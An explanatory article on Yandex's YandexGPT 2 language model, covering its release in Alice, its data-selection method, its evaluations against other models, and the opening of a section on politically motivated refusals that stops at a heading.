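# YandexGPT 2: Yandex's Second Large Language Model, Its Claims and Its Refusals

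## What was YandexGPT 2, and where could people use it?

YandexGPT 2 was a large language model that the Russian technology company Yandex released on 7 September 2023. It succeeded a first version from May that year. Yandex offered it to the public through Alice, its voice and chat assistant, and later to businesses through a paid programming interface. It remained Yandex's newest model for about half a year.

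### Yandex, Alice and large language models

Yandex launched its search engine in 1997 and still depended on search in 2023. In that year's third-quarter letter to shareholders, Yandex (2023) reported a 62.6% share of search. The group also ran a taxi service, an online marketplace called Yandex Market, a web browser and a cloud computing business. Its parent company, then Dutch, was preparing to sell the Russian businesses. The sale to a group of Russian investors closed in July 2024, so version 2 came out under the old owners, and version 4 and later versions came out under the new ones.

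Yandex launched Alice (Alisa in Russian) in October 2017. People speak or type to it to play music, set an alarm, check the weather or order a taxi. It runs in Yandex's apps and on its Yandex Station smart speakers, about 8 million of which had been sold by the autumn of 2023. According to the shareholder letter, Alice had 61.5 million monthly users in September 2023, the month Yandex released YandexGPT 2. That figure includes everyone who asked for a song or a weather forecast, so it doesn't measure how many people used the new model.

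Before 2023, Alice mostly recognised the kind of request a person had made and then called up a matching service, a search result or a separate engine for small talk. Alice also had "skills", small services inside the assistant that a user opens with a key phrase. The first skills from outside companies took orders for things like pizza.

A large language model (LLM), by contrast, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, instead of rules that a programmer writes. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text. A network that does this well enough can continue a question with an answer, or a request for a letter with the letter. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns language and facts from a very large body of text, and in fine-tuning, it learns from example answers to follow requests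 in a suitable form. The request that a user types or speaks is called the prompt.

### The first version, May 2023

Yandex added the first YandexGPT to its virtual assistant, Alice, on 17 May 2023. In its announcement, Yandex said it was the first company in the world to build a next-generation language model into its virtual assistant. Users reached the model by opening a skill called "Let's make it up" (also translated as "Let's get creative" or "Let's think of it") and describing a task. Yandex suggested using it to plan a party, write a business letter, map out a trip or find a wedding present.

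This was a beta version, and Yandex warned that Alice might make factual errors. At first, the model had no memory of earlier requests. Within three weeks, www1.ru (2023) reported on 5 June that an update let the model follow the thread of a conversation, answer clarifying questions and keep the history of the exchange. Yandex described this as technically hard because the network has to judge whether an earlier remark matters to the current request. When Yandex added version 2 to the skill in September, the skill was nearly four months old and already had some conversational memory.

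### The release of version 2

Yandex presented YandexGPT 2 on 7 September 2023 at Practical ML Conf, a machine-learning conference. Yandex's *Press Releases* gives the same date for the announcement. The company described the model in two texts, a public release statement and a post by its developers. The post is available in a rough English machine translation as prog.world's *YandexGPT 2 is a major update to the Yandex language model*.

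The release statement emphasizes rewriting most. According to Yandex, the model could adapt an answer to a given audience or rewrite it in another style or genre. For example, it could explain a complex term to a child in simple words or write an email telling employees about new company rules.

It could also take up to a thousand characters of text from the user at a time and answer questions about it or organize its information. That is about one long paragraph, enough for a short email but usually not for a news article.

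The clearest examples of generating ideas come from the first version. In June, Yandex suggested asking Alice for slogans, startup ideas or dozens of variants of a post aimed at different audiences. The company again included "idea generation" among the categories in which it tested version 2. Another category was answering factual questions, which the developers' post illustrated with an answer that the model had set out as a table.

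Little of this was new in kind. Kelesh wrote in *Yandex launched a new version of YandexGPT 2* that the model solved a wider variety of problems than its predecessor, but letters, plans and ideas were all already available in May. As a measure of quality, Yandex reported that its own staff preferred the new model's answers to the old one's in 67% of cases. The company attributed the improvement to more parameters and better training data.

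The release statement lists two limits besides the thousand-character limit. The training data ended in March 2023, so the model could not have learned from its training about events in the six months before its release, including the launch of the first YandexGPT. At launch, the model was available only to users in Russia.

### Where it ran

People in Russia could use YandexGPT 2 on Yandex Stations, televisions with Alice, Yandex Browser and the results page of Yandex Search. The developers' post and Kelesh also list the Yandex app, which the English release statement leaves out. The omission is probably an oversight, since the app had carried the first version since May.

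The model's usefulness for a task depended on the device. A Station takes spoken requests and speaks its replies, which suits a request for gift ideas but not a pasted paragraph or an answer in a table. For written work, Yandex added the option to expand the conversation with Alice to full screen in Search and Browser.

In all these places, the model was available through the "Let's make it up" skill, as both the developers' post and Kelesh explicitly say. This includes the search page, where version 2 answered in a chat with Alice. Neither account says the model helped rank search results.

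The rest of Alice still ran on older systems. Somebody who asked a Station for the weather in October 2023 without opening the skill was not talking to YandexGPT 2. The best evidence for this is from April 2024, when Yandex moved all of Alice to YandexGPT 3 and explained that users had previously needed a specific phrase to activate the features based on YandexGPT, while the neural network would now drive the entire assistant. By Yandex's count, the share of user queries that Alice could address rose from 60% to 95% with the change. The 60% figure covers the skill and the older systems together just before the switch, so it does not measure YandexGPT 2.

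A strange or evasive reply from Alice in late 2023 is evidence about YandexGPT 2 only if the person who recorded it had opened the skill.

### Summaries and other features under the YandexGPT name

Yandex used the name YandexGPT for several other features in 2023, most of which predate version 2.

Yandex offered article summaries first. In June, it opened a website where anyone could enter a link and get the article's main points, according to www1.ru's *YandexGPT neural network learned to summarize text, anyone can test the service* (2023). The site accepted Russian texts of up to 30,000 characters, thirty times the limit the Alice skill later set for users of version 2. The difference suggests that Yandex ran the summariser and the skill as separate services with their own settings, whichever model each used.

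Summaries of product reviews followed on 14 August, more than three weeks before version 2. According to Yandex, an algorithm first selected detailed reviews from Yandex Market and from the reviews section of Yandex Search. The neural network then picked out the features customers mentioned most often and turned them into a short list of pros and cons. A product needed at least ten good reviews to get a list. Shoppers could click on any item to read the reviews behind it, or press a button to report a mistake.

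Unlike the other features, video summaries arrived a month after version 2, on 6 October. According to www1.ru's *Нейросеть YandexGPT перескажет видеоролики на русском языке* (2023), the feature worked in Browser and Search on videos between two minutes and four hours long. The software transcribed the speech, split the text into meaningful parts and gave each part a timestamp. Version 2 may well have written these summaries, but the date alone does not establish that.

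Yandex may also have moved the older features to the new model after September, but its own texts leave this unclear. The release statement for version 2 lists the places where the new model ran, all of them places with Alice. It then describes article summaries, review summaries and help with product descriptions for Market sellers under the general name YandexGPT. The October shareholder letter mentions an updated YandexGPT, article retelling, review summaries and a beta test of quick answers in Search, but gives no version number for any of them. For the general public, the Alice skill is therefore the only place where the use of version 2 is certain.

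### Access for businesses

From June 2023, companies could apply to test the first YandexGPT through Yandex Cloud, the group's cloud computing arm. Applicants had to describe the task they wanted the model to do so that Yandex's specialists could judge whether the current version was suitable. Interfax's *Yandex to open YandexGPT to testing for business customers* reported that only a limited number of companies would get in and that the test would be free.

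The testers could use the model in two ways. Playground was a web page for trying out prompts and judging the answers. The API (application programming interface) let a company's own software send requests to the model and receive its replies. Yandex Cloud's *YandexGPT API*, a page from this preview stage, suggested using the model to summarise chats and customer reviews, write newsletters and product descriptions, and build customer support chatbots.

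On 19 December 2023 Yandex opened the API, previously limited to companies in Russia, to businesses worldwide. People could still use the model through Alice only in Russia. Yandex said it had received more than 20,000 applications during testing, mainly from IT, retail and banking. Some retail chains already used a product built on the API to answer shoppers' questions on marketplaces and reply to their reviews. Other companies were testing the model in call centres, where it labelled customers' telephone queries and helped robots find the most relevant response.

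The open service offered two models. Yandex recommended the large one for complex work with text. It worked asynchronously, so a customer's program submitted a request and collected the answer later. The simpler one answered in real time and suited search queries and short questions. Customers could also train the technology on their own data, and a chat mode kept track of the conversation.

Yandex called YandexGPT 2 the latest version available through the API, but did not say whether the name covered the large model, the simple one or both. It also did not say whether the Alice skill used the same model as either. Someone who tested YandexGPT 2 through the API in early 2024 and talked to Alice in the same week could therefore have used different models under the same name.

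### The versions that followed

Yandex replaced version 2 in stages. YandexGPT 3 Pro reached the API on 28 March 2024, according to Yandex Cloud's *Third generation YandexGPT models*, and Yandex moved all of Alice to version 3 in April. On 24 October 2024 Yandex introduced YandexGPT 4, which could handle around 60 pages of text at once and came in a stronger Pro version and a lighter Lite version. www1.ru's *"Alice" received Yandex's most powerful language model* (2024) reported that version 4 Pro came to the chat with Alice that December, with smart devices to follow.

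YandexGPT 5 Pro appeared on 25 February 2025, and version 5.1 Pro reached business customers in August. On 28 October 2025, Yandex introduced a new family of models called Alice AI. It built the family's main language model from the weights (the trained parameters) of Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In September 2026, Yandex added Alice AI Foundation LLM, an 80-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch, to the family. Монахова's *Яндекс открыл доступ к новой ИИ-модели Alice AI Foundation LLM* describes this model.

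## How was it trained, and what changed from the first version?

Yandex trained both versions in two stages, pretraining and then fine-tuning. According to its developers, the biggest change in version 2 was a new way of choosing the pretraining text. Yandex also made the model larger and added new example prompts, but it published no figures for either.

### The two stages

Yandex pretrained the first version on publicly available books, articles and websites, using its search technology to select the most useful from billions of documents. It then fine-tuned the model on hundreds of thousands of well-written answers from online crowdworkers and from its AI trainers, the people it employs to write and judge answers.

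According to the developers' post on version 2, in the translation on prog.world, improving one stage cannot solve a problem in the other.

If the pretraining data contain nothing about a certain small museum, the model will not learn its opening hours from thousands of polished example answers on other subjects. A model trained on many pages about the museum may still respond to a question about it with more questions, because web pages often list questions one after another, and training on more web pages would not fix that. The developers' statement is slightly too strong as a strict rule, because someone could write the opening hours into a fine-tuning example. But a few hundred thousand examples cannot replace billions of documents, so the statement is a reasonable guide to where to spend effort.

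It also helps explain why the developers called the new pretraining the key change in version 2, though they said every stage had improved. When they wrote about the first version, they focused on collecting data for fine-tuning.

Yandex published no test that separates the effect of the new pretraining from that of the new fine-tuning data. One such test would fine-tune the new pretrained model on the old data and measure how much of the improvement remained. Even that would not show how much the new pretraining text contributed, because version 2 also had more parameters than version 1, and a larger model usually learns more from the same text.

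### Choosing data with a small model

According to the developers, the hardest part of pretraining is picking the most useful text out of an endless supply. The surest way to test a change to the data is to retrain the large model and measure the result, but this is far too slow and expensive to do for every change. A team can instead save up many changes and retrain once, but it then risks guessing the wrong direction and ending up with a worse model.

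Yandex's developers used to review changes themselves, and they built tools for searching the pretraining data by hand. They compared this work to an art, and it became harder as the data improved because the remaining problems were more difficult to spot.

For version 2, the developers replaced much of this with a quick experiment. If someone proposed dropping every page with many repeated sentences, for example, the team would train a small, fast model on the dataset without those pages and compare it with the same model trained on the old dataset. If the new data gave a better result, the team would accept the change. The developers said this let them test many more ideas in the same time.

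They also admitted that the method's main weakness was that a small model is only a partial guide to how a large one will turn out, but they thought using it was better than working without it. They gave no numbers to support this, such as how often a change that helped the small model also helped the large one.

### How often a small model picks the right data

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) have since measured this on their own models in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that looked better at a small size was also better at 1 billion parameters. They judged the models mainly by their average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

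With models of a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, the choice was right for about 80% of pairs. Twenty-five datasets make 300 pairs, so about 240 choices were right, compared with about 150 expected by chance. By the researchers' formula for compute, a run at 150 million parameters needs about 2% of the compute of a run at 1 billion.

This supports the Yandex developers' view that an imperfect test beats none, but a team that relies on it will still let in a fair number of bad changes. Suppose that 30 out of 100 proposed changes would really help the large model, that the other 70 would harm it, and that the small model gives the right verdict 80% of the time in both groups. The team then accepts 24 helpful changes and 14 harmful ones. That is much better than accepting all 100, but over a third of the accepted changes do damage. (The 30 is invented, since Yandex did not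 say how many ideas it tried or how many it kept.)

For Yandex's purposes, 80% may also be too high an estimate. The study included some quite different collections of web text, while a team working as Yandex described compares a dataset with a slightly altered copy of itself. Smaller true differences are harder to distinguish from chance. Magnusson and colleagues found that changing only the random starting point and the order of the data could shift a 1-billion-parameter model's score on most tests by up to about two percentage points (one standard deviation).

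Some of the errors occur because one dataset may be better for a small model and another for a large one, which a test at a single small size cannot reveal. The researchers often saw the trends cross as models grew, though they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes to the large one, but none gave better decisions for the same amount of computing.

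How well small models predicted the best training data also depended heavily on the test. Very small models could predict which data would do best on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves. On two programming tests, small models gave useful predictions only when the researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers. Yandex did not say how it scored its small models.

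Training settings are a further problem. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticised the common practice of training the small models with identical settings on every dataset. This is less fair than it looks, because different data suit different settings, and the team that trains the final large model will normally tune the settings to its data. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, mattered most.

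One experiment compared a well-known web dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original produced the better small model at one learning rate, and the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate. Yandex was making this kind of decision when it worked on duplicates.

Wang and colleagues then used small models to rank 23 datasets and compared the ranking with that of a larger model whose settings they had tuned for each dataset. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between the two was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose above 0.92 when they lowered the small models' learning rate to less than 0.0001.

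Their explanation starts from a single training step. Part of the step's effect on the model's error grows in proportion to the learning rate and depends on how well the training text matches the test text. Another part grows with the square of the rate and depends on how sharply the error curves around the model's current position. At a very low rate the squared part almost vanishes, so the comparison mostly reflects the match between the texts. At ordinary rates the squared part can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two datasets.

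Yandex's developers wrote that they compared "the same model" on old and new data, which sounds like the practice Wang and colleagues criticised. But the developers did not publish their settings, and the method can work well with a low enough learning rate. Neither study used models larger than about 1 billion parameters, so if YandexGPT 2 was much larger, its developers were extrapolating further than either group of researchers did.

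### What changed in the data

The developers described five of the ideas from this work. Two were classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts into categories. One recognises low-quality text, such as pages with garbled characters, leftover web page code (HTML) or repeated sentences. A model trained on a lot of such text learns to predict more of the same.

The other classifier identifies useful text, because a clean, well-written page can still be useless. The developers counted a text as useful if it contained answers to real requests from users of Yandex Search. Few companies could have applied this definition, since it requires a large record of what people search for. It probably also has a drawback, because the classifier could undervalue short stories or long arguments, which may teach a model a good deal about language without answering a search query. The developers did not say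 how much weight they gave to the classifier's results.

Yandex also increased the share of highly cited texts, but did not say by how much or what it counted as a citation. Citations could be references in academic papers, links from other websites or both.

The fourth change was a better method of deduplication, which removes repeated copies of the same text. Duplicates waste training time and make a model more likely to memorise passages word for word. After the change, duplicates made up less than 0.5% of the data, but the developers gave no earlier figure for comparison. They also did not say whether they counted only exact copies or also near-copies, such as the same news story with a different headline, which are harder to detect.

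The last item was a tool for measuring what Yandex called "factual completeness", the share of real factual queries from Yandex Search that the pretraining data could answer. Yandex raised this share from 70% to 80%, which cut the share of queries with no answer in the data by a third.

The model does not necessarily answer the other 800 correctly. When it replies, it has only its parameters, not its training data, and a fact that appeared once among billions of documents may leave little trace in them. The data may also contain conflicting answers. The model's accuracy on those queries could therefore be much lower than 80%, which describes only the training data. In Yandex's own comparison of the two versions, factual questions were among the categories with the smallest gain.

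If developers favour texts that answer search queries and then measure how many search queries their texts can answer, the share of queries answered should rise. That is still a real improvement for an assistant that people use to ask questions, but it is weak evidence that the data became better in other respects.

### A larger model, new examples and synthetic data

In its release statement, Yandex said it had increased the number of parameters, improved the training process and added new prompt examples and synthetic data to the dataset. The developers did not mention the parameters or the synthetic data in their post, but they discussed small test models and classifiers, which Yandex left out of the release statement.

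Prompt examples are normally used in fine-tuning, to train the model on the kinds of request it will receive and how to respond. Yandex defined synthetic data as "artificially generated material based on real information". This could mean, for example, having a language model write questions and answers about a real article. Yandex did not say what generated its synthetic data, how much there was or which stage of training used it.

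### No RLHF yet

The developers had not yet introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when they released version 2, but they were preparing to. In RLHF, people compare different answers to the same request. Developers usually train a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. Fine-tuning on examples, by contrast, teaches a model to imitate good answers but never shows it that one of its own attempts was worse than another.

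Yandex's AI trainers compared answers from versions 1 and 2 to test the new model. The developers' statement means that those judgements were not used for RLHF at the time. It also means that if version 2 composed its own refusals at launch, it had not learned them through RLHF.

Yandex had adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by 2025. Featherless' *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-instruct* (2025) lists both RLHF and fine-tuning on examples in the training of a small fifth-generation model.

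### What Yandex did not disclose

Yandex did not disclose YandexGPT 2's number of parameters, the size of its training dataset, its architecture (how the network's parts fit together) or how much computing power it used. For the first version, Yandex had at least said that it used its own supercomputers.

Yandex had been much more open about YaLM 100B, an earlier model that it released in 2022 for anyone to use. The model's page, *YaLM 100B*, lists 100 billion parameters, 1.7 terabytes of text in English and Russian, and 65 days of training on 800 A100 graphics cards. YandexGPT 2 was a different model, so these figures can't be assumed to apply to it.

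Yandex became more open again with some later models. PromptLayer's *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain* describes YandexGPT 5 Lite, from 2025, as a model with 8 billion parameters and an architecture like that of LLaMA, Meta's family of models. Yandex first trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 60% of them from web pages and 15% from code, and then on another 320 billion tokens of high-quality data. Yandex also posted the model's weights and configuration file, so outsiders can check its size and structure. Yandex offered version 2 only through its own services, where users could see its answers but couldn't inspect the model.

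## How much better was it, and who checked?

Yandex's own judges preferred YandexGPT 2's answers to the first version's on about two-thirds of tasks. This is good evidence that the model improved, but it doesn't show by how much. Outsiders did very little testing of version 2. Official examiners marked its answers to a school literature exam, two researchers measured its summaries, and another compared its writing with that of two rivals.

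### Yandex's test against the first version

Yandex's developers collected 500 user tasks, chosen to be as varied as possible, and gave each one to both versions. According to Yandex's release statement, AI trainers then compared the two answers for accuracy, completeness, factual correctness, grammar, style and other qualities. In this side-by-side comparison, version 2 had a win rate of 67%, meaning that its answer won on about 335 of the 500 tasks.

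The developers also sorted the same 500 tasks into groups. In their post on prog.world, they reported that version 2 won 69% of the text generation tasks, 68% of the summary and text analysis tasks, and 66% of the tasks that asked for ideas. It won 62% of both the factual questions and the tasks that asked for a style to suit an audience or character.

Yandex did not say whether the trainers knew which version wrote each answer. If they knew, they may have favoured the new model without meaning to.

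### What 67% means

Two equally good models would each win about half the time, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. If there were no ties, version 2's 67% win rate means it won about twice as often as it lost.

Some later accounts misread the figure as a 67% gain in quality. Systems-analysis.ru's *YandexGPT (language model)*, for example, lists version 2 with a "+67% quality improvement". A win rate doesn't measure the size of an improvement, because the judges record only which answer is better. If a new model made one fewer spelling mistake in every answer and was otherwise identical, careful judges might prefer it nearly every time, giving it a win rate close to 100% even though few users would notice the difference.

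Yandex's 2024 test of two smaller models shows how much a win rate can differ from a gain in benchmark score. www1.ru's *Spell check, data analysis* (2024) reported that YandexGPT 3 Lite, a light model for business customers, answered better than YandexGPT 2 Lite in 68% of cases. It gave only 6% more correct answers on YaMMLU_ru, a Russian version of a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The multiple-choice test covers much less than the comparison did, and neither result applies to the full version 2.

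### How much could be luck?

Version 2 won 335 of 500 tasks, or 67%, with a 95% range of about 63% to 71% from sampling error alone. Two equal models would win about 250 tasks each, and chance would almost never give either more than 290, so the trainers' preference for version 2 was real.

This calculation treats the 500 tasks as a random sample, but the developers deliberately picked dissimilar ones. That gives unusual requests more weight than they have in daily use. If a tenth of all requests were for birthday greetings, they would make up about a tenth of a random sample but perhaps only one or two of Yandex's 500 tasks. The 67% therefore describes performance over a wide variety of tasks, and the share of everyday requests that version 2 answered better could be higher or lower.

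The order of the five categories is much less certain. Yandex did not publish how many tasks each one contained. If a category had 100 tasks, a result of 62% would have an uncertainty range of about 52% to 72%, which includes the results for all the other categories. The seven-point gap between text generation and factual questions could easily be due to chance.

If each task belonged to exactly one category, the published figures show that the five categories were not all the same size. Equal categories would give an overall win rate of 65.4%, and rounding can't explain the difference from 67%. Text generation and summarising, where version 2 did best, probably had more than an equal share of the tasks. If so, the categories for style and factual questions may well have had fewer than 100 tasks each, which would make their results even less precise.

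### What the win rate leaves out

Yandex published no figures for how much better the winning answers were. Version 2 could have won 335 tasks narrowly and lost many of the others badly, or the reverse. Someone using the model for work may care more about the bad losses.

Yandex also did not explain how it treated ties. The developers wrote that they counted how often the new model's answer was better, which suggests that a tie did not count as a win. In that case, the other 165 tasks include both ties and losses. If 65 of them were ties, for example, version 2 would have lost 100 tasks and won more than three times as many. If Yandex left ties out or counted each as half a win, the same 67% would reflect a different mix of wins, ties and losses.

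A win also doesn't mean the answer was right. If both versions gave the wrong year for a battle, a trainer could still prefer the clearer or more complete answer. This matters most for the factual questions, where a 62% win rate is possible even if both versions gave many wrong answers.

Yandex did not say how many trainers judged each task or how often they agreed. Random mistakes by trainers pull a win rate towards 50%. If they had picked the worse answer by accident 15% of the time, a true win rate of about 74% would have come out as 67%. A shared preference, such as for longer answers, could instead have raised or lowered the result.

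*MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) calls side-by-side comparison by people the most reliable way to evaluate a model's free-form answers. But it proposed this for a public benchmark, whereas Yandex chose the tasks, employed the judges and published only the percentages.

### The comparison with GPT-3.5

Yandex also compared version 2 with GPT-3.5, a model from the American company OpenAI. In September 2023 it had already announced that its basic model was "steadily surpassing" ChatGPT 3.5, particularly when answering in Russian, according to *Russian ChatGPT rival passes university entrance exams*, a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The report gave no figures for this claim.

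Taylor's *YandexGPT 2 Surpasses GPT 3.5 in Russian Language Queries* later repeated Yandex's report that version 2 gave the better answer in 63% of cases. The article is undated, but it mentions events of early December 2023 as past. It gives no sample size. The 95% confidence interval would be about 59% to 67% with 500 queries and about 54% to 72% with 100, so version 2 would be ahead in either case.

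Both models answered the same queries, and AI trainers chose the better answer without knowing which model had written it. This prevents the trainers from favouring an answer just because it came from their employer's model. But they also write example answers for Yandex's models, so they may still prefer the style taught by the company's guidelines, which OpenAI's model had never learned.

The choice of queries probably helped version 2 too. According to Taylor, they came from anonymous requests made to YandexGPT 2 itself. People tend to stop asking an assistant for things it does badly, so requests for help with, say, English texts or long documents were probably rare in the test. Those who kept using version 2 may also have learned to phrase requests in ways that worked with it.

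Alexey Gusakov, the technical director of Yandex Search, defended the choice, saying that such comparisons serve to "solve product problems, create new functions and develop business", and that abstract benchmark numbers were not the aim. This is a good reason to use these queries if Yandex wants to know whether its own users would be better off with GPT-3.5. But the result then applies to those users, and testing the broader claim that version 2 was better than GPT-3.5 in Russian also requires queries from people who use other assistants.

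Gusakov also said that real requests made up "a significant part" of the test, which implies that some queries came from elsewhere. Yandex did not describe those.

OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The 63% says nothing about how version 2 compared with it.

### Why the win rates do not add up

Yandex Cloud reported that in Yandex's March 2024 tests, YandexGPT 3 Pro beat YandexGPT 2 in 67% of cases and ChatGPT 3.5 in 64%.

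These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier 63% if each model has a single level of quality. A win rate of 67% means odds of about 2 to 1, and 63% means about 1.7 to 1. The simplest formula for such contests, also used for chess ratings, multiplies these odds, so version 3 Pro should have beaten GPT-3.5 at about 3.5 to 1, or in 78% of cases instead of 64%.

The most likely explanation is that the tests used different tasks. The March test included complex tasks as well as simple user requests. On the simple requests alone, version 3 Pro beat ChatGPT 3.5 in 70% of cases, closer to 78% but still well short of it. OpenAI may also have improved its model between the two tests, or favourable queries may have raised version 2's 63%. Yandex published too little to separate these causes. Whatever the cause, readers can't combine win rates from different tests to work out how far one model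 is ahead of another.

The 67% figure is also easy to attribute to the wrong model because Yandex reported it for version 2 against version 1, for version 3 Pro against version 2, and, on a later Yandex Cloud page, for version 5 Pro against its predecessor. Yandex reported 70% for version 4 Pro.

### The literature exam

In October 2023, Yandex announced that YandexGPT 2 had passed the literature paper of the Unified State Exam, which Russian school leavers take to get into university. The model took several versions of the paper from practice exams held between 2021 and 2023. It answered the short questions, analysed a work of literature and wrote an essay. Yandex entered the answers on exam forms and sent them to official examiners to mark, according to www1.ru (2023).

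Version 2 scored 55 points out of 100, passing comfortably but doing somewhat worse than the average student. RT gave the minimum for university entrance as 40 points and the students' average in 2022 as 63, while www1.ru put the average at 64.

The exam result is better evidence than a win rate in one respect, because the examiners did not work for Yandex and marked against a standard that existed before the model. Yandex still ran the test and announced the result. It did not say whether the examiners knew a machine had written the answers, how many attempts the model had at each question, or how Yandex combined the marks from several papers into one score.

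Yandex said that the training data did not contain the answers to these papers. That rules out the simplest form of cheating, but the data almost certainly included a lot of writing about the same classic books. This doesn't invalidate the result, since students also read criticism before exams, but a good answer about a famous novel may reflect the model's memory more than its ability to analyse an unfamiliar text.

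The exam's extracts can also be much longer than the thousand characters Alice accepted from users of version 2. Yandex may have split the text or run the model outside Alice, so an ordinary user might not have been able to repeat the test.

Sber, the Russian bank that makes the rival model GigaChat, held a similar test in social studies. HSE University's *Specialists from the HSE Institute of Education Confirm GigaChat’s Erudition* reported that GigaChat scored 67 points, against a student average of 56.4, under the supervision of the university's own commission. YandexGPT 2 scored below the student average, but it took a literature exam with an essay, which may be harder for a language model than one in social studies.

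### An independent test of summaries

The most detailed independent test of version 2 is by two Russian academics, Дагаев and Попов (2024). *Сравнение автоматического обобщения текстов на русском языке* compares automatic summaries of Russian texts by a model they call YaGPT2 and six other services. They submitted the article on 29 December 2023, so they must have done the work within four months of version 2's release.

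The researchers drew texts at random from three Russian collections: Gazeta (news articles), XL-Sum (BBC articles) and WikiLingua (how-to guides). They report using 100 texts but don't make clear whether that means 100 from each collection or 100 in total. Each service summarised the same texts, and the researchers scored the summaries with seven automatic measures, including ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with a reference text.

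| Service | ROUGE-1, Gazeta | ROUGE-1, XL-Sum | ROUGE-1, WikiLingua | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaGPT2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 81% |
| GigaChat | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Bing AI | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 60% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 58% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 54% |
| YouChat | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 45% |
| Bard | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 42% |

YaGPT2 had the lowest ROUGE-1 score on all three collections. It also came last each time on ROUGE-L, which counts matching words in the same order, and on METEOR, which also counts synonyms and related word forms as matches.

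This result doesn't contradict Yandex's report that summarising and analysis was one of version 2's strongest categories. Yandex compared version 2 only with version 1, and a model can be much better at summarising than its predecessor but still worse than its rivals.

But the low scores may largely reflect how short the summaries were. YaGPT2 cut the texts by 81%, more than any other service. In their conclusion, Дагаев and Попов say their measures compare the generated texts with the original ones. If they used the full articles as the reference, even a good short summary would score badly, because a summary a fifth as long as an article can't contain much more than a fifth of its words. If they used summaries written by people, length would matter less, but a very short summary would still tend to miss words in the reference.

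YaGPT2 did better on the measures meant to capture meaning. On BLEURT, which uses a neural network trained to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, it came third of seven on WikiLingua and fourth on XL-Sum, but second to last on Gazeta. When the researchers combined all the measures and the reduction in length into one weighted score, Bard came last on the Russian texts, although it had beaten YaGPT2 on ROUGE-1 every time. The ranking thus depends heavily on how much weight brevity gets.

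The researchers did not say how they accessed YaGPT2. They used texts of 1,024 tokens, usually well over a thousand characters in Russian, so they probably did not paste whole texts into Alice. They left the model out of their tests on English texts because, they wrote, it did not work with English.

### A hands-on comparison

*Структурные и филологические особенности текстовых генеративных нейронных сетей* (Мальцев, 2024) compared YandexGPT, GigaChat and ChatGPT (running on GPT-3.5) as tools for journalists. The work lasted from September to December 2023. Мальцев calls the Yandex model only "YandexGPT", but the dates and a cited Yandex web page with "2" in its address suggest it was version 2.

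Мальцев gave all three services the same requests and analysed the language of their answers. When asked how they processed information, all three replied in correct Russian, but YandexGPT's reply was the least detailed. Мальцев also asked for a news item about two Aeroflot planes named after the politician Vladimir Zhirinovsky and the poet Gavriil Derzhavin.

Мальцев judged ChatGPT the best of the three for its range of abilities and how consistently it answered. Both Russian services were marked down for refusing some requests, which would not have happened in a test of writing quality alone.

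This is the opposite of Yandex's result for version 2 against GPT-3.5, but it is weaker evidence on the quality of individual answers because one person judged the texts and knew which service had written each. But Мальцев had no stake in Yandex's product, and he chose requests for a particular profession instead of taking them from Yandex's users. A journalist in late 2023 could reasonably have preferred ChatGPT even if version 2 gave better answers to most of what people asked Alice.

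### Missing from the Russian benchmarks

A benchmark tests many models on the same tasks under the same conditions, so it can show how they compare. The obvious one for Russian is MERA, which a group of companies and universities published in January 2024. Its 21 tasks include logic, arithmetic, general knowledge and computer code.

MERA's web page *About the project* lists YandexGPT among the models that need independent evaluation and warns that "each company will claim the superiority of their models". Yet YandexGPT was not among the 19 models that Fenogenova and colleagues tested for the launch. The best of those, a small model from the French company Mistral, scored 40.0 out of 100, compared with 88.7 for people and 20.5 for random guessing. No MERA score for YandexGPT 2 has been found since, so it can't be placed on this scale.

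One reason may be that, for many tasks, MERA's software needed a model's internal scores, called logits. It used them to check which possible answer the model gave the highest probability, instead of grading a written answer. Companies that offer a model only through an API often don't share these scores. Fenogenova and colleagues named ChatGPT and GPT-4 as models that this requirement could exclude.

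A company could get around the problem by running the tests on its own model. MERA's *GigaChat Pro* lists a closed model that Sber's GigaChat team submitted, and MERA's *GigaChat-Pro* (2024), a July entry, gives an overall score of 0.537. Yandex could presumably have done the same, and may have done so privately, since MERA publishes a result only if the submitting team asks. Yandex also had a commercial reason to be wary, because most of the researchers behind MERA worked for SaluteDevices, formerly SberDevices, which began as part of Sber, Yandex's rival.

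Later Russian evaluations came too late for version 2. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes the POLLUX project, in which human experts assessed models by type of task and by separate criteria. This would have supplied much of the detail missing from Yandex's win rates, but the Yandex model tested was YandexGPT 4 Pro. By September 2026, the best models had matched or passed people on several of MERA's original tasks, and MERA (2026) launched a redesigned set. Outsiders can run version 2 on any of these tests only if Yandex makes it available.

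## Which political questions did it refuse, and why?

In November 2023, when YandexGPT 2 was Yandex's newest model, Alice refused to say what had caused the war in Ukraine. That refusal may have come from YandexGPT 2 or from an older part of Alice. There is much better evidence that later versions refused questions about the war, the killings in Bucha and the death of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. In 2024 a Yandex manager explained publicly that a bad answer would probably have led to a ban.

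### Refusals while version 2 was current

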